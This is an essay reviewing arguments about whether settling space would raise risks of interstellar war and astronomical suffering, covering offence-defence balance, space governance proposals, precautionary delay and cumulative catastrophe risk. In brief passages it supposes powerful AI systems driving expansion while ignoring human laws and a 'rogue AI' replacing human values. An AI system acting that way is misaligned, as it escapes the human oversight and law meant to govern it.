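Gottlieb asks whether settling space would make each danger worse than staying on Earth would. He thinks people will probably alter their bodies with machines either way, and isolated laboratories in space might make such research safer. He also sees no reason for colonists to relax the rules on artificial superintelligence, since distance would not protect them from it. Roy (2020), in a review of *Dark Skies*, likewise expects these technologies to arrive with or without settlement. He thinks colonies on Mars might help restrain a tyrannical world government. But he concedes that small settlements may have to control their people very closely,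 because one dangerous person could wreck the life support.

War is harder to dismiss, and Gottlieb suspects it is a real problem. He suggests that bases across the solar system would help people deflect natural asteroids, which might make up for an increase in deliberate strikes. This is doubtful, because asteroids large enough to wipe out humanity hit Earth only about once in a hundred million years. A single deliberate strike of that size in the same period would cancel the entire benefit. Settlement would reduce the danger only if hardly anyone ever tried such an attack, or if defences stopped almost everyone who did.

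A 100-tonne spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could devastate a country. It would carry about as much energy as 10,000 megatons of TNT. That is thousands of times less than the impact that killed off the dinosaurs, so Roy exaggerates in warning that a space shuttle at that speed would be a planet killer.

Ćirković complains that Torres treats settlement of the solar system, nearby stars and other galaxies alike, and he thinks it naive to expect a colony on Mars to lead to new species and deadly conflict. He is probably right about new species, which would take a long time to evolve. But people can go to war without becoming different species, and his military arguments are much weaker within the solar system, where ships take months and the undefended stars are out of reach. War and government would both be practical within the solar system and difficult between stars.

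### Whether strong defences would be good news

The offence-defence balance is whether the technology of the time makes it easier to attack or to defend. Most people would prefer it to favour defenders. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, support this view with a model of two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defenders have a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a few weapons are enough to deter it. They do less well when attackers have a large advantage, and worst somewhere in between.

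Baumann argues that strong defences may nevertheless be worse for s-risks, because outsiders could neither stop nor deter a ruler who tortured his own population. The two-state model does not count this harm because it measures how well states do, and a cruel state could do very well.

The research organization Forethought raises the same worry in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) and points out that punishment across such distances would come very late. At the speeds in Torres's example, torture victims at Gliese 581 would wait a century for help from Earth, even if the rescuers left at once and won.

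If attackers had the advantage, outsiders would have more power over a cruel regime but might still be unable to rescue anyone. Lasers and projectiles would kill the prisoners along with the guards. Only an invasion could free them, and invasion fleets are the least promising weapon in Wiblin's analysis. The threat of destruction might deter a ruler who wanted to live. But cruel rulers could threaten their gentler neighbours too, and everyone would be under pressure to strike first. Outsiders would also have to want to intervene, and Forethought expects that many would prefer not to interfere.

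Strong defences would make conquest rarer and rescue harder, but irreversible losses could occur whether attack or defence was easier. Where attack was easy, a first strike could wipe out a people and its culture, although others might resettle the planet. A single aggressor might also defeat all its rivals, leaving nobody to challenge its values. Where defence was easy, the lasting harm would come from whoever settled a place first. Wiblin thinks the long-term division of the universe's resources will be decided almost entirely during a settlement phase of a few million years. A regime that was cruel at the end of that phase could remain so until its own people overthrew it or its rulers changed their minds. Animals could not overthrow it, and simulated minds probably couldn't either.

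Whether strong defences or easy conquest would be worse depends partly on values. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive should hope for strong defences, because many independent settlements would then be very hard to wipe out. Someone who gives priority to preventing extreme suffering may fear a permanent torture state, which strong defences could protect, more than a war that kills quickly. But they also have reason to worry about easy conquest, because it would let a cruel regime take over settlements that would otherwise have been decent.

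Outsiders might not have to fight. Wiblin suggests that a civilization that objected to what another was doing could often get it to stop through negotiation or trade, with fewer resources than fighting would take, and strong defences would not prevent this. But it would be difficult to check that the other side had kept its promise. Forethought notes that, from space, a computer running one kind of mind would probably look much like a computer running another. Paying regimes to stop being cruel could also encourage others to threaten cruelty.

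Physicists and engineers could already investigate part of the military question by estimating how tightly a laser can be focused over several light-years, how early a telescope could spot a fast projectile, and how much energy deflecting it would take. Estimates for neighbouring stars would be the most useful, because settlers would reach those long before other galaxies.

Evidence from within the solar system is harder to apply. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that attackers now have the advantage in space, while other military analysts consider the balance nearly even. Resolving that disagreement would tell us little about wars between stars, because satellites follow predictable orbits within easy reach of weapons on Earth. A colony on Mars could show how quickly settlers' values change and whether they can become independent peacefully. But Earth and Mars could exchange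 messages within an hour, so good relations between them would not prove that settlements could trust each other when replies took decades.

Some scholars of war argue that states that believe attack has the advantage over defence act on that belief, even when it is wrong. Settlers judging their neighbours by decades-old news could easily make that mistake.

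## Whether to delay expansion until it can be governed

Once settlers have left for another star, people on Earth will have little influence over what they do. Any rules for interstellar settlement and means of enforcing them would therefore probably have to exist before the first ships leave. Baumann (2020) argued in *Space governance is important, tractable and neglected* that longtermists should start working on such rules now.

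### Baumann's case for early rules

Baumann thinks large-scale settlement could lead to cooperation that almost everyone would welcome, or to wars that cause astronomical suffering. Rules might work across interstellar distances only if every colony had monitoring and enforcement from its founding, so that none had to wait for help from home. He also expects early work on governance to have unusual influence, because governments compete mainly over near-term uses of space and few companies yet have a stake in what happens around other stars. But governments may not want to discuss the subject at all.

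Existing law does little to govern expansion into space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which is still in force, lets every country explore and use space but forbids any of them to claim sovereignty over a celestial body. It also requires states to supervise their companies' missions, though any state can withdraw with a year's notice. The later Moon Treaty would have given the international community jurisdiction over celestial bodies, but few countries joined. *Space Citizen*, a paper on reforming these arrangements, says they date from a time when states were the main actors in space but are still an important foundation.

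Baumann doesn't claim to know what the best system would be. He wants one that makes major wars less likely and allows others to stop anyone who causes great harm. He expects that, by default, space will end up divided among owners who do as they like on their own territory. He opposes this because nobody could then stop a moral catastrophe on someone else's property. He suggests three alternatives:

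- Owners keep their territory, but others can veto a use of it if enough of them consider it malicious.
- Nobody owns territory, and a central authority permits particular uses of particular resources, much as local governments grant planning permission.
- Space is a commons under shared democratic control.

A veto would work best against an isolated sadist. It would do little to stop a cruel practice that most settlers accepted, as most people now accept factory farming, because too few would vote against it. The other two systems have the same weakness if the authority or the majority does not care about the victims. All three also depend on enforcement, and Baumann admits that conventional enforcement between galaxies is impossible.

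Later events might also undo whatever people agree on now. For example, powerful AI systems might drive the expansion and ignore human laws. Baumann replies that early institutions could still set a precedent, especially if change is gradual. Both views have some historical support. The United States broke many of its treaties with Native American nations when settlers wanted their land, yet the laws of war have kept some force even though states often violate them.

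A few months later, in *Thoughts on space colonisation*, Baumann was more doubtful that large-scale settlement would happen soon. He suggested trying to prevent the social changes or population pressure that might drive people into space. If he is right that the danger comes from technological capacity rather than settlement itself, a treaty about who may settle where would miss much of the problem. Permits for using matter and energy would cover more of it, because they could also apply to machines controlled from Earth.

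Kovic thinks a worldwide ban on settlement is unrealistic because governments and companies are already working towards it. He calls instead for governance that would reduce the risks, and suggests designing it by working backwards from the best long-term future to the rules that would lead there. Other longtermists are less sure that such work would achieve much. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, good foundations could be enormously valuable, but how to make a difference is less clear than in the organization's top priority areas. *Space governance is not a cause area* recommends treating the subject as support for other longtermist work rather than as a separate goal.

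### A federation from the start

Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, proposes a more ambitious plan, in which space settlements could belong to a world government from their founding. He agrees with Deudney that lawless expansion would be dangerous, but thinks humanity needs a world government anyway to deal with nuclear weapons, climate change and other global threats.

Crawford would begin by giving the United Nations' existing space bodies more authority. The UN could then create a world space agency, or revive its Trusteeship Council to oversee human activities in space. He hopes the UN will eventually become a federal government that handles only what its members cannot manage alone, and that this federation will later extend to other planets.

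His model is the United States, which grew from 13 states to 50 without any of them becoming totalitarian. He credits this largely to a constitution that guaranteed each new state a republican government from the beginning. He doesn't think the solar system is too large for such a federation. A radio message takes about five hours to reach Pluto, whereas a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks in 1787.

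The American example is less reassuring about suffering than about war. Crawford acknowledges the Civil War but argues that federation prevented many other wars between the states. But federation mainly protected the people it represented. Slavery continued under the Constitution for more than 70 years, and westward expansion devastated Native Americans. An interplanetary federation might keep peace among its members while animals and simulated minds suffered in every one. Crawford's comparison of message times also fails beyond the solar system, since a radio message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star.

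Deudney doubts that humanity can govern space well when it has not managed to govern Earth. He also fears that rival worlds would push a free world government towards tyranny. He told Crawford that he wanted to postpone expansion for at least several centuries, not give it up. Crawford worries that by then humanity might have missed its chance to gain a foothold in the solar system.

### Tomasik's bargain

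People who prioritize preventing suffering may have little say in any of these institutions. Tomasik advises them to stop opposing expansion if its supporters agree to safeguards, such as not spreading wildlife and not running simulations that suffer. He expects someone to develop the technology regardless of what its critics do, and thinks whoever develops it will eventually hold most of the power.

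Suppose, with invented numbers, that opposition has a 1% chance of preventing all the suffering that expansion would cause, while a bargain has a 50% chance of preventing a tenth of it. On average, the bargain prevents five times as much. Tomasik also compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the best strategies never cheated first. Tomasik recommends never cheating first either, but would withdraw cooperation for a time if the other side ignored concerns about suffering.

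This bargain works only while each side can respond to what the other does. Settlers around another star would have little to fear from breaking a promise, and their grandchildren would not have made the promise themselves. The bargain is more credible when supporters can keep their side before launch, for example by leaving animal embryos off the ship. Tomasik also suggests that the two camps could stop funding opposing campaigns and give the money to a project they both like.

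### The precautionary argument

If nobody has workable rules yet, humanity could wait until somebody does. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt defends this position in *The Case Against The Stars* (2026). He argues that we should not do something now if it meets four conditions:

- It is effectively irreversible.
- It carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe, meaning one whose probability is reliably above zero.
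- Nobody can reliably prevent that catastrophe under present conditions.
- We can postpone it without giving up comparable benefits.

Caleb Peppiatt's examples of irreversible steps include sending microbes to other stars, founding independent colonies that can expand further, and launching self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them onward.

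The slower of these launches would be easier to undo. Stone, who also favours waiting, points out that a later ship could overtake one sent in the next few decades. If the first ship travels at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, and another follows *T* years later at a higher fraction *w*, the second catches the first after *vwT*/(*w* − *v*) light-years. A ship at 1% of the speed of light, followed a century later by one at 10%, would travel just over one light-year before being overtaken, about a quarter of the way to Proxima Centauri. A probe at 90%, followed only ten years later by one at 99%, would travel 99 light-years, far enough to have reached any of thousands of stars.

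Settlers might reject outside rule even if others caught up with them. Stone hopes they would accept an invitation to join a common system of government, but is uneasy about the idea and concedes that their star system might be easy to defend. Microbes sent by probe could not resist, and there might be time to act even after they landed, since microbes existed on Earth for roughly three billion years before animals evolved. But someone would have to know where the probe had gone and be willing to sterilize a living planet.

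Microbes, however, could be the first cargo sent into space irreversibly. Sandberg, in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, expects cheaper spacecraft and microscopic cargoes to make missions to seed other worlds with microbes practical and affordable very soon. *A longtermist case for directed panspermia* presents such missions as a hedge against the loss of all life on Earth. Soryl and Sandberg (2025), in *To seed or not to seed*, note that ethical theories that value life for its own sake support the idea, but warn of astronomical suffering if sentient life evolves.

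Peppiatt's condition about risk is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. Baumann estimates the probability of an s-risk at one in a thousand or more, which would be more than enough, but one in a trillion would also be enough if we could be sure the probability was no lower. Almost every irreversible act carries some risk of that size. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether anyone could prevent the catastrophe and on what we would lose by waiting.

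At present, nobody could reliably prevent a catastrophe in another star system, and it is unclear what would change that. Peppiatt wants people to demonstrate robust safeguards before they go, but nobody can show in advance that a safeguard will last a million years among settlers light-years away. If he requires that much certainty, people will never go. Several centuries of decent government on Mars might meet a looser standard, but would leave plenty of doubt about other stars.

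Waiting would lose little if, as Bostrom argues, greater safety is worth millions of years of delay, but humanity has to survive the wait. If the risk of existential catastrophe stayed at Ord's estimate of one in six per century, the chance of avoiding one for three centuries would be about 58%. Leaving earlier would avoid only part of that risk, because young settlements would depend on Earth and some disasters would reach them too. Losing the chance to expand would also matter less to someone who gives strong priority to preventing suffering than to someone who expects a settled galaxy to be wonderful.

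Peppiatt exempts settlement within the solar system because he thinks people may be able to govern it more reliably. This fits Kohler's limit on how far governments can reach, which includes all the Sun's planets but no other star. But Deudney expects most of the dangers he describes to arise within the solar system, so being inside that limit does not make settlement safe. A colony on Mars might also learn to launch interstellar probes on its own, and so become one of the independent, expanding colonies that Peppiatt wants to prevent. The exemption therefore makes sense only while someone can inspect launches from every settlement.

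### How small risks add up

Peppiatt's argument requires only some risk of catastrophe. Stone argues that catastrophe would be almost certain in a galaxy of independent settlements, because any one of them might start a disaster that destroyed them all.

Suppose each of *N* systems has a probability *p* of starting such a disaster in any century. The chance that at least one does so within *t* centuries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Nt*). If *p* is one in a billion, a million systems have about a 63% chance of producing a disaster within 1,000 centuries and over a 99% chance within 5,000.

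The calculation assumes that the systems are independent. If they all relied on the same safeguards, and those safeguards had an even chance of working everywhere and forever, the total risk could never exceed 50%, however many systems there were. The calculation also assumes that the danger never declines. If the risk in each system halved every 100 centuries, the total for a million systems would level off at about 13%.

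The disaster must also be able to spread. Stone guesses a 50% chance that vacuum decay is physically possible, and a 20% chance for strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Self-replicating machines seem certain to be possible, and Stone gives them a 75% chance of being able to end a galactic civilization. A reader of Stone's essay replied that most such disasters either can be defended against or depend on doubtful physics. For machines, this agrees with Wiblin's view that well-prepared defenders would have the advantage.

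Another of Stone's readers suggested that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could put some people permanently out of danger. This would work only if the expansion of the universe eventually carried the probes beyond each other's reach. Within one galaxy, vacuum decay spreading at the speed of light would catch every probe, because they all travel slower than light.

Stone's argument is about destruction and does not show that settlement would increase suffering. A disaster that killed everyone in the galaxy would also end any suffering there. Stone thinks the most likely motive for causing such a disaster would be to end astronomical suffering, and concludes that preventing the disaster requires preventing the suffering too.

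Stone sets six requirements for a government that could do this. It would have to spread with the settlers or ahead of them, and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would have to know every way to cause a galactic disaster or astronomical suffering, observe anyone doing so, and have the power to stop them. It would also need to find emerging alien civilizations and either work with them or become part of their government. Stone admits that this much knowledge and power sounds like a description of God, and thinks it might take a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

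One reader replied that humanity would almost certainly build a superintelligence before it settled other stars, so the settlements would have such a government from the start. Stone answered that the first mission might leave before a superintelligence existed. That seems unlikely for a crewed ship, since Stone cites a median forecast of 2248 for such a mission, but a small probe could leave much sooner.

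### Whether control would mean repression

Ćirković thinks this kind of control could be worse than the dangers it is meant to prevent. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, he points out that people who stay on Earth may also grow apart as they alter their bodies and minds. If diversity leads to war, it should do so more easily on one planet, where enemies are within reach. Torres's argument would therefore justify suppressing diversity on Earth too. Ćirković blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity, and says nobody has shown that suppressing diversity would cause less suffering than allowing it.

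Stone concedes that the government described sounds authoritarian, and this is a serious objection to it. A ruler with the power to stop cruelty in every system could also use that power to impose it. Without such a ruler, cruelty on that scale would require thousands of separate governments to go wrong.

The objection is weaker against a ban on interstellar launches. States already license rockets, and people barred from releasing self-replicating probes can still live and think as they please. But a ban would become more intrusive as launches became cheaper, because if any laboratory could send microbes to another star, the authorities would have to monitor every laboratory.

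### Aliens and rival powers

Also, if humans hold back, another species could settle the galaxy instead. Ćirković warns that aliens might cause more suffering than humans would, and that an Earth without colonies would be an easy target if settlers are as warlike as Torres expects.

Tomasik calculates how likely alien settlement would have to be for someone who cares only about reducing suffering to prefer that humans settle space. Suppose that aliens would cause twice as much suffering as humans by settling our part of the universe, and would come with probability *P* if humans did not settle it. By DiGiovanni's reasoning, human settlement is then better if *P* is greater than one half. But competition or a rogue AI might replace human values, with probability *Q*, and the result might be as bad as alien settlement. Human settlement is then better only if *P* is greater than (1 + *Q*)/2.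 Tomasik sets *Q* at one half, which raises the threshold to 75%, and he finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come.

These figures compare settling space with never settling it. For a temporary delay, the relevant figure is the chance that aliens arrive before it ends. Even if they were certain to arrive within the next billion years, and equally likely to do so at any time in that period, the chance of their arriving in the next thousand years would be one in a million. Ćirković's objection is therefore much stronger against staying home forever than against waiting.

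Some people hope that settlers could rescue alien animals from suffering, but Peppiatt doubts that humanity could do this reliably. Tomasik adds that nobody has found any such animals, and that a civilization able to reach them could use far more of a star's energy than the animals do and run many more minds that might suffer.

Aliens also complicate Stone's case for waiting, because human restraint would not stop them from starting a disaster that spread across the galaxy. Stone suggests that once humanity has a suitable government, it should probably expand as fast as possible, before other civilizations develop independently.

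Rival powers on Earth are a more immediate problem for anyone who wants to wait. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a country with a much weaker economy could overtake the leading power by building a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Peppiatt's exemption for the solar system might allow this, and a country with that much energy could launch many interstellar probes. Other countries might then be too weak to stop it, so countries would need to agree on limits before any of them gained such a lead.
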